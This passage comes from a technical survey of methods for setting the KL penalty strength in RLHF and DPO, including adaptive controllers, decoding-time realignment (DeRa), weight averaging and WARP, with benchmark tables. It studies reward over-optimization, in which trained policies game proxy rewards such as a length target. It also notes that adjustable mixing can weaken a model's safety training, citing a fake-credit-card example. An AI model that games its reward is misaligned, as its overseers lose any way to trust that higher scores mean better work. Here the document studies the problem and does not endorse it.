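Moskovitz and colleagues tried to directly locate the point where higher reward stops meaning better quality. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of an everyday conversation, using two rewards. METEOR scores how closely the line's wording matches the real reply. The other reward uses a classifier to check whether the line has the same intent as the real reply, such as asking a question or giving information.

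The team used the average of six other automatic measures as a stand-in for true quality. Three measured overlap with the real reply, and three measured variety. The team picked measures that would eventually fall as the rewards rose, and did not try to imitate human preferences. The experiments therefore test whether the method can find a known turning point, but not whether it makes a better chatbot.

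The team first trained PPO on each reward alone, with no KL penalty. The quality score rose and then fell, and the team called the reward value at that peak the "proxy point". The two rewards are correlated, so the best combination differs from the two separate proxy points. The team found it by fitting a surface to the quality scores and taking the highest point, which was at a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48.

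ξ-PPO, the paper's most successful method, reverses the usual objective: it keeps the policy as close as possible to the reference model, subject to each reward hitting its proxy point. Each reward has its own Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the reward is too low and falls while it is too high. If a multiplier becomes negative, training pushes that reward back down.

Over five seeds, ξ-PPO finished with a higher quality score than PPO with fixed weights on the rewards. It also held up better when both methods ran three times as long. However, the thresholds had to be accurate. Setting them 10% too low made quality level off early, and setting them 10% too high led to the over-optimization the method was meant to prevent.

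This version saves no training runs. The team used ten runs to find the proxy points and, for a fair comparison, gave PPO the same number to tune its weights. A second version searches for the thresholds during a single, longer run, using the Nelder–Mead method. It keeps three candidate pairs of thresholds, trains the policy to reach each pair and measures quality there. It then replaces the worst pair with a new one on the opposite side of the other two, and repeats.

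The longer run took about 20 hours on one Nvidia A100 GPU, while an ordinary PPO run took 8 to 10 hours. Ten PPO tuning runs and a final run would therefore take 88 to 110 hours. The single-run method scored well on quality, so it saved roughly four-fifths of the computing time on this task.

There are several reasons to expect a smaller saving elsewhere:

- The range of thresholds that the policy could reach was small, so, as Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge, the search had a moderate chance of starting with a good pair.
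- In a further test with three rewards, the method beat PPO with a third of the total training steps, but the added reward, BLEU, was also one of the six measures in the team's quality score.
- The search needs a trustworthy measure of quality while training is under way. The team capped the time on each pair at an eighth of the run, so a full run visits at least eight pairs. If people had to judge each one with the 384 comparisons estimated earlier, that would take about 3,070 comparisons, more than the 1,920 needed for a five-value sweep.

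Constrained RLHF also gives up the main advantage of a target KL, because a threshold of 0.48 is in the units of one particular reward and a new reward model needs a new threshold. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which used the method as a baseline with a learned reward model, again had to train PPO without a penalty and compare its reward with a gold model's scores to find the proxy point.

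Moskovitz and colleagues used a smooth function (tanh) to keep the multipliers between −1 and 1, and reduced the optimizer's momentum because the multipliers otherwise stayed high for too long after a reward reached its threshold. The 2025 paper ran into the same delay and had to switch from tanh to simple clipping.

A more theoretical weakness is that the standard guarantees for this kind of training cover the average of all the policies produced during training, not the final policy a developer would use. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses that gap, but the user still has to specify a threshold for every constraint.

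### Three controllers from 2026

Recent controllers differ mainly in what they measure. Zhou (2026), in *Pixelis*, trained an 8B model that answers questions about images and videos by using tools such as zooming and object tracking. Its controller aims for a KL of 0.15 nats per token and tries to stay between 0.10 and 0.20. It is a PID controller, a type common in industrial machinery, which responds to the current error (proportional), the accumulated past error (integral) and the latest change in the error (derivative):

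new β = β × (1 + 0.30 × error + 0.05 × accumulated error + 0.10 × change in error)

This controller reacts much faster than the 2019 rule. If the relative error stays at 0.5, as in the example of 9 nats against a target of 6, β doubles in four updates instead of 35. To guard against the instability this speed can cause, Zhou smooths the KL measurements, caps the accumulated error at 5, keeps β between 0.001 and 100, and turns off the derivative term for the first 100 steps.

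The controller kept the policy in range. While the model continued to learn from unlabeled test questions, its KL from a moving average of the policy had a median of about 0.16 and a 95th percentile of about 0.19. Without KL control, the KL passed 0.40 and accuracy collapsed, so some restraint was necessary, but a well-chosen fixed β might have worked as well. The same three gains worked in both of Zhou's reinforcement learning phases, but Zhou recommends retuning them one at a time for models of other sizes.

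In *EXPO*, Lin, Gong and colleagues (2026) set β according to accuracy instead of distance from the starting model. They trained models on mathematics problems with GRPO and multiplied a base β of 0.02 by (tanh(accuracy) + 1)/2, where accuracy is the share of correct answers in the current batch. β is therefore 0.01 when every answer is wrong and about 0.018 when every answer is right. The idea is that drifting from the starting point can do more harm to a model that is succeeding than to one that is failing.

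The team tested this change separately from the paper's other proposal, which selects training questions of medium difficulty. The scores below are the percentage of problems that an 8B model solved in at least one of 32 attempts.

| Method | Average over six benchmarks | AIME 2025 | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with fixed β | 74.04 | 63.33 | 76.18 |
| With adaptive β | 75.16 | 73.33 | 75.52 |
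| With question selection | 76.29 | 73.33 | 76.88 |
| With both | 76.70 | 76.67 | 76.70 |

Adaptive β raised the average by 1.12 points, but the whole gain came from AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, so three problems are worth ten points. The average on the other five benchmarks fell slightly. The adaptive run also had a weaker penalty throughout, because the multiplier is always below 1, and this alone could explain any benefit. A run with β fixed at about 0.014 would show whether the adaptation matters, but the ablation compares adaptive β only with a fixed β of 0.02.

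Lin and colleagues call the mechanism "parameter-free" because it adds no parameter beyond the existing β. However, someone must still choose the base β, and in discussing limitations they describe the function's shape as tuned for this kind of task. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adjusts β more finely, setting it for each training example in a method that learns directly from preference pairs.

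*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids a fixed β because the scale of its reward is unknown. Its method, Direct-OPD, applies reinforcement learning to a small model and then uses the change in that model's log-probabilities as a reward for training a larger one. By the formula for πᵦ, this change equals the small model's original reward divided by its own effective β, plus a constant for each prompt. Neither that β nor the constant can be recovered from the two saved versions of the small model.

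The controller adjusts β based only on whether the average reward in a batch is positive or negative. If it is positive, β rises by 1%, which discourages the larger model from exploiting the signal too much. If it is negative, β falls by 1%, which lets the larger model move further away from text that the small model learned to avoid. β stays between 0.5 and 2.5, and crossing that range takes about 160 updates, roughly half of a standard 300-step run.

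Feng and colleagues swept over fixed values of β and found that the best value differed between pairs of small and large models. Higher reward did not reliably come with better accuracy. With the controller, the average reward settled near zero, as intended. But the limits on β, 0.5 and 2.5, still depend on the unknown scale of the small model's signal, which is the problem that motivated the controller. If another small model produced a signal ten times as strong, β would have to be ten times as large to have the same effect, and the upper limit could prevent that. The team acknowledges that the best KL strength still depends on the pair of models.

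### Why most teams returned to a fixed β

Each controller replaces the single setting β with several others. The table counts the settings a user would have to choose or inherit, excluding those of the underlying training algorithm.

| Controller | Settings | Evidence on how much they matter |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 4: target, starting β, gain, clipping limit | A larger target gave higher reward but less natural text |
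| Moskovitz and colleagues, single run | At least 8: four search coefficients, starting thresholds, time cap, tolerance for reusing results, momentum | Thresholds 10% off lowered quality; the team did not tune the search coefficients |
| Zhou | 12: two ends of the KL range, starting β, three gains, two limits on β, cap on accumulated error, warm-up, smoothing, update interval | The same gains worked in two phases at 8B; Zhou advises retuning at other sizes |
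| Lin and colleagues | 2: base β, shape of the function | The ablation tests one shape and one base β |
| Feng and colleagues | 4: starting β, step size, two limits on β | The best fixed β varied between pairs of models |

Having more settings doesn't necessarily mean more tuning, because many of them only affect how quickly β responds, and their defaults may work well across many tasks. But the target and the thresholds determine where the policy ends up, and no default for them can be right for every reward model. A developer who is unsure which values to use still has to train several models and compare them.

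According to Lambert, common practice has returned to a small fixed β, or to no KL penalty in many recipes with verifiable rewards. TRL, a widely used open-source library for this kind of training, included an adaptive controller in version 0.11.4, but its developers deleted it in a later rewrite. Another public codebase, open-instruct, uses a fixed β of 0.05.

Lambert records the deletion but gives no reason for it. He observes that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than learned reward models, which makes the KL penalty less important and a controller less useful. The difficulties described above probably contributed too: a fixed β is easier to implement, cannot drift during a run, and takes no more work to choose than a target KL. A controller is still useful for comparing algorithms or random seeds at the same distance from the reference model.

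## Training once and setting the strength afterwards

A controller changes β during training, but the run still ends with one model at one distance from the reference model. Another approach is to train once and adjust the distance afterwards by blending the trained model with its reference. Trying a new strength then requires generating text, but not training another model.

### One trained model implies the others

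Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, proposed a method called DeRa that blends the two models' predictions. It relies on the closed-form optimum from the first section:

πᵦ(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Suppose a developer has trained at β and wants to know what a different strength, β/λ, would have produced. Call that policy π′. The same formula gives

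π′(y) = π₀(y) · exp(λ · r(y)/β) / Z′

The exponential here is exp(r(y)/β) raised to the power λ, and by the first equation exp(r(y)/β) equals Z · πᵦ(y)/π₀(y). Substituting this removes the reward:

π′(y) ∝ π₀(y) · ( πᵦ(y) / π₀(y) )^λ = π₀(y)^(1−λ) · πᵦ(y)^λ

The factors of Z are the same for every response, so they cancel when we rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. The result is a geometric mixture that equals the reference model when λ is 0 and the trained model when λ is 1. Values of λ above 1 correspond to a weaker penalty than the one used in training.

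In the earlier example of a question with one correct answer, training at β = 1 raised that answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.23. Setting λ = 5 in the mixture gives 0.94, which matches the earlier table's entry for β = 0.2. The calculation uses only the two models' probabilities, so anyone who has downloaded both models can do it without the reward model.

### Mixing one token at a time

Nobody can compute the mixture over whole responses, because rescaling would require a sum over every possible response. DeRa instead applies the same idea to each token. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function exponentiates the logits and rescales them into probabilities. DeRa runs both models on the text so far and samples the next token from

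softmax( λ × trained logits + (1 − λ) × reference logits )

Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, "Sure" and "Sorry". The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which correspond to logits of 1.39 and 0. A model trained at β = 0.1 gives them equal probability, with both logits at 0.

| λ | Implied β | Mixed logit for "Sure" | Mixed logit for "Sorry" | Probability of "Sorry" |
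|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 1.39 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.05 | −1.39 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.02 | −5.55 | 0 | 0.996 |

Training made "Sorry" more likely, and values of λ above 1 continue in that direction beyond anything the trained model learned to do.

### Where the rule stops being exact

The proof applies to whole responses, and mixing token by token can give a different result. In an example with two-token responses, the reference model starts with A or B equally often. After B, only one second token is possible, and the reward is 0.69. After A, two second tokens are equally likely, one leading to a reward of 1.10 and the other to 0.

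At β = 1, the optimum multiplies the probability of the response that starts with B by 2, and those of the two that start with A by 3 and 1, before rescaling. The factors for the A responses average 2, so the trained model still picks A half the time. The reference and trained models therefore give the first token the same probabilities, and DeRa leaves A at 50% for every λ. The true optimum increasingly favours A as the penalty weakens, because the best response starts with A.

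| λ | Chance of starting with A, true optimum | Chance of starting with A, DeRa |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 56% | 50% |
| 5 | 79% | 50% |

In this example the error is negligible for λ below 1 and large for λ = 5.

The proof also assumes that training reached the optimum for its β, but real runs often stop before that. In the idealized calculation from the section on search costs, a short run raised the log odds of the better response by about 1 whether β was 0.1 or 0.01. Using DeRa to mix the β = 0.1 model at λ = 10 would raise them by about 10, while retraining at β = 0.01 for the same number of steps would raise them by only about 1. DeRa also multiplies any accidental changes that training made, so a harmless quirk at λ = 1 may become a serious fault at λ = 10.

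### Does it predict what retraining would do?

Liu and colleagues tested DeRa on the Reddit summarization task from Stiennon and colleagues. They used T5-Large, an older model with about 770 million parameters, and trained it once at β = 0.1. They then mixed it with its reference model at λ = 0.5, 0.67, 1, 2, 5 and 10, equivalent to β = 0.2, 0.15, 0.1, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. For comparison, they also trained separate models across this range.

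Each model summarized 1,000 test posts, and PaLM 2, a Google language model, chose the better summary from each pair. DeRa's results indicated that penalties weaker than β = 0.1 gave better summaries, and the retrained models confirmed this. The win rates of the mixed and retrained models generally agreed, even for λ above 1. With 1,000 comparisons, each win rate has a margin of error of up to about three percentage points, so the test could find a promising range of strengths but not reliably rank two similar ones.

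The mixed and retrained models differed more on a second measure, which was how often each model assigned a higher average log-probability per token to the summary that people had preferred. The results were close at small λ and grew further apart as λ increased, as the team expected for values above 1.

They repeated the summarization test with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model and keeps β in its loss. This time the mixed models' results suggested a stronger penalty than 0.1, whereas the earlier test had suggested a weaker one. The mixed models' results were again correlated with those of the retrained models.

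A useful substitute for retraining should also reproduce reward hacking. In a simpler experiment, the team used PPO to train a small T5 model to write summaries of 40 to 50 tokens, with no reward for quality. As λ rose, both the mixed and retrained models hit the target length more often and lost more quality comparisons. A developer could therefore have predicted the decline in quality without training at the weaker penalties.

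### Two models in memory, or one more run

Running DeRa takes twice the memory and twice the decoding time of an ordinary model, because it needs predictions from two models for every token. The extra computation is small for a test on 1,000 prompts but becomes large for a product with millions of users.

Liu and colleagues therefore suggest trying many values of λ on a validation set to find a promising β, then retraining only at that β. Comparing six strengths this way takes two training runs instead of six. At the 8,000 GPU-hours per run that Huang and colleagues reported for a 14B model, training would take 16,000 GPU-hours instead of 48,000. The work of judging the outputs would stay the same.

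The team tried this with Zephyr-7B, a public chat model trained by DPO at β = 0.1. They varied λ from 0 to 2 and had GPT-4 score the answers to MT-Bench, a set of 160 chat questions, from 1 to 10. The original strength was close to the best, but λ = 0.5, which approximates a stronger penalty of β = 0.2, did nearly as well. The team suspected that the stronger penalty would preserve more of the reference model's mathematical ability, and retrained at β = 0.2 to test this.

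The retrained model scored 7.23 on MT-Bench, against 7.37 for the original. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, it scored 30.0%, against 12.7% for the original and 36.5% for the reference model, so the new penalty recovered most of the accuracy lost in alignment training. Scores on five other benchmarks fell slightly on average. The λ sweep had shown only that a stronger penalty would do little harm in chat, so a developer who did not test mathematics would have had no reason to choose one.

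Keeping λ adjustable after release also lets users turn down the safety training. When asked how to make a fake credit card, Zephyr gave instructions at λ = 0, warned against it at λ = 1, and gave an incoherent refusal at λ = 10.

The choice of β for the single run still matters. Mixing is more reliable with λ between 0 and 1 than above 1, which favours training with a weak penalty and then moving back towards the reference model. But weak penalties are also the most likely to ruin a run, and mixing may not repair the damage. If training makes a useful token e²⁰ times less likely than it was under the reference model, setting λ = 0.5 still leaves it e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times less likely before rescaling.

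### Larger models and verifiable rewards

*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary DPO with DeRa at λ = 2, which halves the implied β, on newer models of several sizes. The scores below are win rates on two AI-judged chat benchmarks. AlpacaEval's are adjusted for response length.

| Model | AlpacaEval, DPO | AlpacaEval, λ = 2 | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, λ = 2 |
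|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.4 | 4.5 | 15.6 | 9.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.4 | 4.5 | 11.6 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.2 | 36.5 | 45.5 | 58.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.2 | 28.6 | 26.2 | 36.3 |

Raising the strength substantially improved the two larger models without further training. The results for the smaller models were mixed or worse. The paper lists the same two AlpacaEval scores under DeRa, one with the length adjustment and one without, for both small models, so one pair may be a copying error. The team did not retrain any of the models at half the β, so the results show that λ = 2 can improve a model, but not that it predicts the effect of training with a weaker penalty.

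To avoid running two models, the same paper trains a new copy of the reference model to imitate the mixture, a process called distillation. Zhu and colleagues tested this in the RLVR setting, using a 1.5B reasoning model and DeepScaleR, a version of that model trained with 3,800 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on mathematics. Each distilled model needed only 200 training steps.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | Reduction in tokens |
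|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30.0 | 80.2 | none |
| Distilled, λ = 0.5 | 38.3 | 83.7 | 17% |
| DeepScaleR itself | 37.5 | 85.2 | 34% |
| Distilled, λ = 1.5 | 41.3 | 85.2 | 37% |
| Distilled, λ = 2 | 37.5 | 85.0 | 42% |
| Distilled, λ = 5 | 31.3 | 84.0 | 48% |
| Distilled, λ = 10 | 29.6 | 81.6 | 51% |

Reinforcement learning had made the model more accurate and more concise. Raising λ above 1 kept shortening the answers, but accuracy was falling by λ = 5. The apparent peak at λ = 1.5 on AIME 2024 deserves little weight because its lead over DeepScaleR is nine correct answers out of 240 (30 problems with eight attempts at each). There was also no distilled model at λ = 1, so the effect of distillation is hard to separate from the effect of λ.

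*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) tests the mixing rule more strictly. It combines several trained models to predict the result of training on a new reward, then compares each mixture with a model actually trained on that reward. If the new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, the ideal policy is again a geometric mixture, in which each model's exponent is the weight of its reward in the sum. Most experiments used a 0.6B model.

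On mathematics problems, the mixtures came within 1.3 percentage points of the trained models' accuracy and within 15 tokens of their average length. For models trained by PPO or GRPO on other rewards, all 43 mixtures were closer in KL divergence to the trained model than the reference model was. For models trained by DPO, this was true of only 13 of 32 mixtures, even though the mixtures earned similar rewards to the trained models. A mixture of DPO models can therefore match a retrained model's score but behave quite differently.

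Hamidieh and colleagues also had to increase the strength of some mixtures, because their GRPO and DPO recipes discarded the reward's original scale. They point out that the theory assumes training with a KL penalty. If a model was trained without the penalty, a developer can still mix it with its starting point, but λ then doesn't correspond to any particular β, and the developer can't use the mixture to search for β.

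### Averaging the weights instead

A cheaper kind of blending averages the models' weights. If θ₀ stands for the reference model's weights and θ for the trained model's, the averaged model has weights

(1 − η) × θ₀ + η × θ

where η usually lies between 0 and 1. The result is a single ordinary model, with no extra memory or decoding time. Evaluating it at several values of η gives a series of points, each with its own reward and KL divergence, and so traces a frontier from one trained model.

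Researchers have found that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model are often connected by a straight line of weights along which performance stays high, a property called linear mode connectivity. This helps explain why averaging their weights can work at all. Averaging should also act like a change in β if fine-tuning moves the weights only a little, because the logits then change roughly in proportion to the weights. Moving the weights a fraction η of the way to their fine-tuned values then moves the logits by about the same fraction, which is DeRa's rule with λ = η.

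Close to the reference model, the gain in reward grows in proportion to η, while the KL divergence grows in proportion to η². Halving a small η therefore halves the gain in reward but cuts the KL divergence by three-quarters.

The approximation gets worse as the models become less similar. Liu and colleagues tried both kinds of mixing on Zephyr-7B and found that averaging weights was feasible but gave lower MT-Bench scores than mixing logits.

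### Averaging compared with a β sweep

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared averaging with the KL penalty. They are a different team from the one behind EXPO. The alignment tax is the loss of existing abilities, such as translation or reading comprehension, that often accompanies RLHF. The team measured how much of those abilities a 3B model, OpenLLaMA, kept at each level of reward.

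Most of their experiments used rejection sampling, in which the model generates 32 responses to each prompt and trains on the one the reward model scores highest. Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the alternatives, which included stopping early, penalizing changes in the weights, and training low-rank adapters. For PPO, the team compared averaging with KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Larger penalties partly reduced the alignment tax, but averaging preserved much more ability for the same reward.

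The comparison does not show that averaging makes a search over β unnecessary, because the team first tuned β by grid search, along with PPO's learning rate, batch size and number of passes over each batch. Across more than 20 runs, lowering β towards 0.05 raised the final reward, but below 0.05 the model collapsed before reaching its best reward. The penalty therefore also kept training stable, which averaging afterwards cannot do. Once a developer has found a β at which training works, averaging could replace the part of the search that balances reward against lost abilities.

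Lin and colleagues recommend an averaging ratio of 0.2, which they report reduces the alignment tax without hurting alignment. In the paper's formula, 0.2 is the trained model's share, so the average would be 80% reference model. Preserving alignment would be less surprising if 0.2 were the reference model's share, so both readings are worth testing before using the number.

The best ratio also varied across the network's layers. When the team averaged only the first eight or so of the model's 26 layers, both the reward and the other abilities improved. Their refined method divides the layers into three groups and chooses a ratio for each, keeping the average ratio fixed. It chooses the ratios that maximize the probability of responses sampled from the trained model, without further reinforcement learning. Dividing the layers into six or nine groups raised the reward but lowered reading comprehension,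 which the team attributes to overfitting.

### WARP

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, used weight averaging to improve the frontier and accepted a higher training cost. Their method has three stages:

1. Train several policies separately, each with a KL penalty that measures distance from a moving average of its own past weights instead of from the fixed reference model.
2. Merge the policies by spherical interpolation, which combines the directions in which their weights moved without shrinking the size of the change.
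3. Average the merged model with the starting model, using η to choose a point on the frontier.

A developer can then repeat the procedure from one of the averaged models, usually the one at η = 0.3.

The team trained Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO. With a fixed reference and no penalty, the policy quickly began reward hacking, and the KL divergence reached 200 after about 1,000 steps. With the penalty, the reward levelled off at about −0.62 for β = 0.1 and −0.46 for β = 0.01. A moving reference at β = 0.1 reached higher reward, because the penalty loosened as the reference followed the policy. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) later used a similar moving reference for mathematics and search tasks, with a new estimator of the KL divergence.

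The third stage most resembles a sweep. The team merged two policies and evaluated η at 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. At the same KL divergence, the averaged models earned more reward than the checkpoints saved while training the two policies. Merging more policies, up to five, did better still. A possible explanation comes from *Rewarded soups* (2023), which averages models trained on different rewards. It suggests that averaging also cancels some of the random variation between runs, and so can beat training a single model on the combined reward.

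These frontiers plot scores from the reward model used to train the policies. Ramé and colleagues used the largest reward model they had, so they had no stronger one to use as a gold reward, and they acknowledge that its scores become less trustworthy far from the starting model. They therefore also compared their models' answers with those of Mixtral, another open model, on a scale where 0.5 means slightly better and 1 means better. The average score was 0.07 for a single policy with a moving reference, 0.13 after one round of WARP, 0.18 after three rounds and 0.17 after five.

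WARP takes far more training than a single run. The first round trained two policies for 9,000 steps each, the next two rounds used 7,000 steps per policy, and the last two used 5,000. WARP's best result took three rounds, or 46,000 steps, which is about as much training as the sweep it might replace, with five values of β at 9,000 steps each. WARP also keeps β as a setting and adds the update rate of the moving reference, the number of policies, the number of rounds and η. Of these, only η can be changed after the final round without further training.

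## Preference losses that adapt or remove β

Blending lets developers try new penalty strengths with little compute, but they still have to train the first model, often with a reward model and a reinforcement learning loop. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither because it trains directly on pairs of responses. Its runs take far less compute, but its loss still includes β, which developers have to tune. Later losses adjust β automatically or remove it, though they usually add another setting.

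### Where β sits in the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023. It starts from the closed-form optimum in the first section, πᵦ(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β · log( πᵦ(y) / π₀(y) ) + β · log Z

A reward model predicts that a labeler prefers response w to response l with probability σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The subtraction removes β · log Z, which is the same for both responses. DPO then puts the policy in training, π, in place of πᵦ. For a pair in which the labeler preferred w, the loss is

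−log σ( β · h ), where h = log( π(w) / π₀(w) ) − log( π(l) / π₀(l) )

The quantity h is the amount by which training has raised the log odds of the better response over the worse one. It starts at zero.

Each pair's gradient is scaled by β · σ(−β · h). The sigmoid factor starts at 0.5 and shrinks as h grows, reaching 0.1 when h = 2.2/β. That is 22 nats at β = 0.1 and 220 nats at β = 0.01, so a smaller β lets training separate the two responses much further.

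Preference datasets usually contain one label per pair, and in that case the loss keeps falling however large h becomes. β controls how quickly the gradient shrinks as h grows, so the learning rate and the length of the run also determine how far the policy moves. Identity preference optimization (IPO) instead uses the loss (h − 1/(2β))², which gives every pair a finite target for h. The target still depends on β and is 50 nats at β = 0.01.

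### Cheaper runs, longer searches

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) compared eight preference losses in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. Each run on a model of 3 to 8 billion parameters took 3 to 6 hours on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs, or 24 to 48 GPU-hours. The 14B reinforcement learning runs described in the section on search costs took about 8,000 GPU-hours each. DPO uses far less compute per run, even allowing for the difference in model size.

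Teams have used some of the saving to run wider searches. In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) tuned DPO and SimPO, a loss that uses no reference model and adds a second setting, γ. They first fixed the learning rate and varied the other settings, then tried four learning rates with the two best combinations.

| Loss | First stage | Second stage | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7 values of β | 2 settings × 4 learning rates | 15 |
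| SimPO | 2 values of β × 6 values of γ | 2 settings × 4 learning rates | 20 |

At 24 to 48 GPU-hours per run, the DPO search would take 360 to 720 GPU-hours. Across the four models studied, the two searches add up to 140 runs, not counting any for the paper's new method.

The best β for DPO was 0.005 on two of the four models, 0.01 on another and 0.05 on the last. Since 0.005 was the smallest value in the grid, the optimum for the first two could be lower. SimPO's best β was 2.5 on all four models, but that was the larger of only two candidates.

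Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six values of β for each loss, usually with four learning rates. Their grids imply 126 runs for DPO alone, across six combinations of model and data. The whole project used about 651 GPU-days, or 15,600 GPU-hours, which is close to as much compute as a single 32B reinforcement learning run used in the earlier comparison.

| Model and task | Best β for DPO | Best learning rate |
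|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Reddit summaries | 0.05 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, chat | 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 0.003 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 0.005 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Qwen2.5 14B, mathematics | 0.05 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |

The best values of β span a factor of 33. The table also compares model sizes on the same data, which the RLHF sweeps did not. The best β fell by about two-thirds between the 3B and 8B Llama models, and by half between the two Qwen models. Neighbouring settings often score alike, so the exact factors are unreliable, but these results don't support assuming that the best β stays the same as models grow.

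The ratio of the learning rate to β may transfer better. Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted quality against this ratio and found similar curves for the 3B and 8B models, with small shifts. The best ratios were nearly equal for the Qwen models, at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 6 × 10⁻⁶, but differed by a factor of three for the Llama chat models.

On the 8B chat model, DPO's best run had a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 26.8%, and its three best runs averaged 26.2%, so a developer who used any of those three settings would have lost little. For ORPO, another of the eight losses, the best run reached 28.3% and the three best averaged 25.7%. These averages cover only the top of each grid, so they don't measure how much the win rate falls when β is wrong by a factor of ten.

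### Adjusting β batch by batch or pair by pair

β-DPO, a method from 2024, starts from the observation that the best β depends on the data. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, reproduce its figures. When the two responses in each pair were close in quality, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate from 43% to 33%. When they were far apart, the same change raised it from 7% to 31%.

β-DPO therefore keeps a running average of the reward margin, β · h, over recent batches. It raises β above a preset value when a batch has an unusually large margin and lowers it when the margin is unusually small. The user has to choose the preset β, how strongly β responds and how quickly the running average changes.

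*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* points out that the result depends on how many pairs each GPU processes at a time, and that a large margin doesn't always mean a good pair. In one example, a DPO-trained model gave a very large margin to a pair of responses to a question about the singer Bessie Smith's background, even though the preferred response mostly listed links and the rejected one at least attempted an account of her life.

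The paper's own method, ε-DPO, picks a value of β for every pair:

1. Compute the log odds of the better response over the worse one under the current policy.
2. Estimate what those log odds would be at β/(1 + ε) and β/(1 − ε), by mixing the policy's logits with the reference model's as DeRa does.
3. If the log odds rise steadily as β falls, use the lower value for this pair. If they rise steadily as β rises, use the higher value. Otherwise keep β.
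4. After the update, set β to the average of the values used in the batch.

DPO already runs both models on every pair, so the estimates need no extra passes. The settings are ε and a starting value for β. With ε = 0.01, β takes at least 69 updates to double.

If the mixing were exact for whole responses, step 3 would only check the sign of h. Moving to the lower β would change the log odds by ε · h, so β would fall whenever h was positive and rise whenever it was negative. But the method mixes one token at a time, which makes the test less predictable. The paper includes a pair with a clearly positive margin for which the method would still raise β.

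On average, ε-DPO raises β for pairs with smaller margins, while β-DPO raises it for pairs with larger margins. Despite this difference, both beat ordinary DPO in the scores below. AlpacaEval scores are length-adjusted win rates.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3 | 32.6 | 26.8 | 16.3 |
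| β-DPO | 43.4 | not listed | not listed | not listed |
| SimPO | 44.7 | 33.8 | 32.1 | 21.0 |
| ε-DPO | 46.4 | 36.7 | 35.6 | 17.2 |

A plausible explanation is that the fixed β was too large. The ε-DPO team copied its starting value of 0.01 from an earlier search for DPO and took the baseline scores from earlier reports. In the wider searches above, the best β for chat was often below 0.01. Larger values of ε also made the policy move away from the reference faster, as a falling β would. A run with β fixed at 0.003 or 0.005 would help separate the benefit of adapting β from the benefit of lowering it.

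A second experiment partly addresses this. The team trained a 2B Gemma model on human dialogue preferences at four starting values of β, from 0.01 to 0.5. ε-DPO had a higher best win rate than DPO. ε-DPO also reached a given win rate at a lower KL divergence than trust-region DPO, which updates the reference model instead of adapting β. Adapting β may therefore help in itself, but the team still had to sweep over β in this experiment.

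The main experiments also searched over three values of ε and four learning rates, or 12 combinations. This count excludes the search for the starting β, which was left to others.

### RePO, the limit of a large β

Simple preference optimization (SimPO), which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, removes the reference model. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses:

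M = log π(w) / |w| − log π(l) / |l|

where |w| and |l| are their lengths. The loss is −log σ(β · M − γ), so γ asks for a minimum gap between the responses. Here β no longer weighs distance from a reference model, although it keeps its name. It is also larger than in DPO because of the division by length: a β of 2.5 spread over 500 tokens is 0.005 per token.

β and γ interact. Fan and colleagues trained a 2.8B model on pairs of responses similar in quality and found that lowering γ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3% to 49%. The same change barely mattered on pairs far apart in quality. But they used β = 2 for the first group and β = 10 for the second, so the required gap in M, which is γ/β, fell from 3 to 0.5 in the first group and from 0.6 to 0.1 in the second. The difference in sensitivity may come from these ranges as much as from the data.

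Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, remove β by letting it grow without limit. Write g for γ/β, the required gap, and u for g − M, the amount by which a pair falls short of it. SimPO's loss is then

log( 1 + exp(β · u) )

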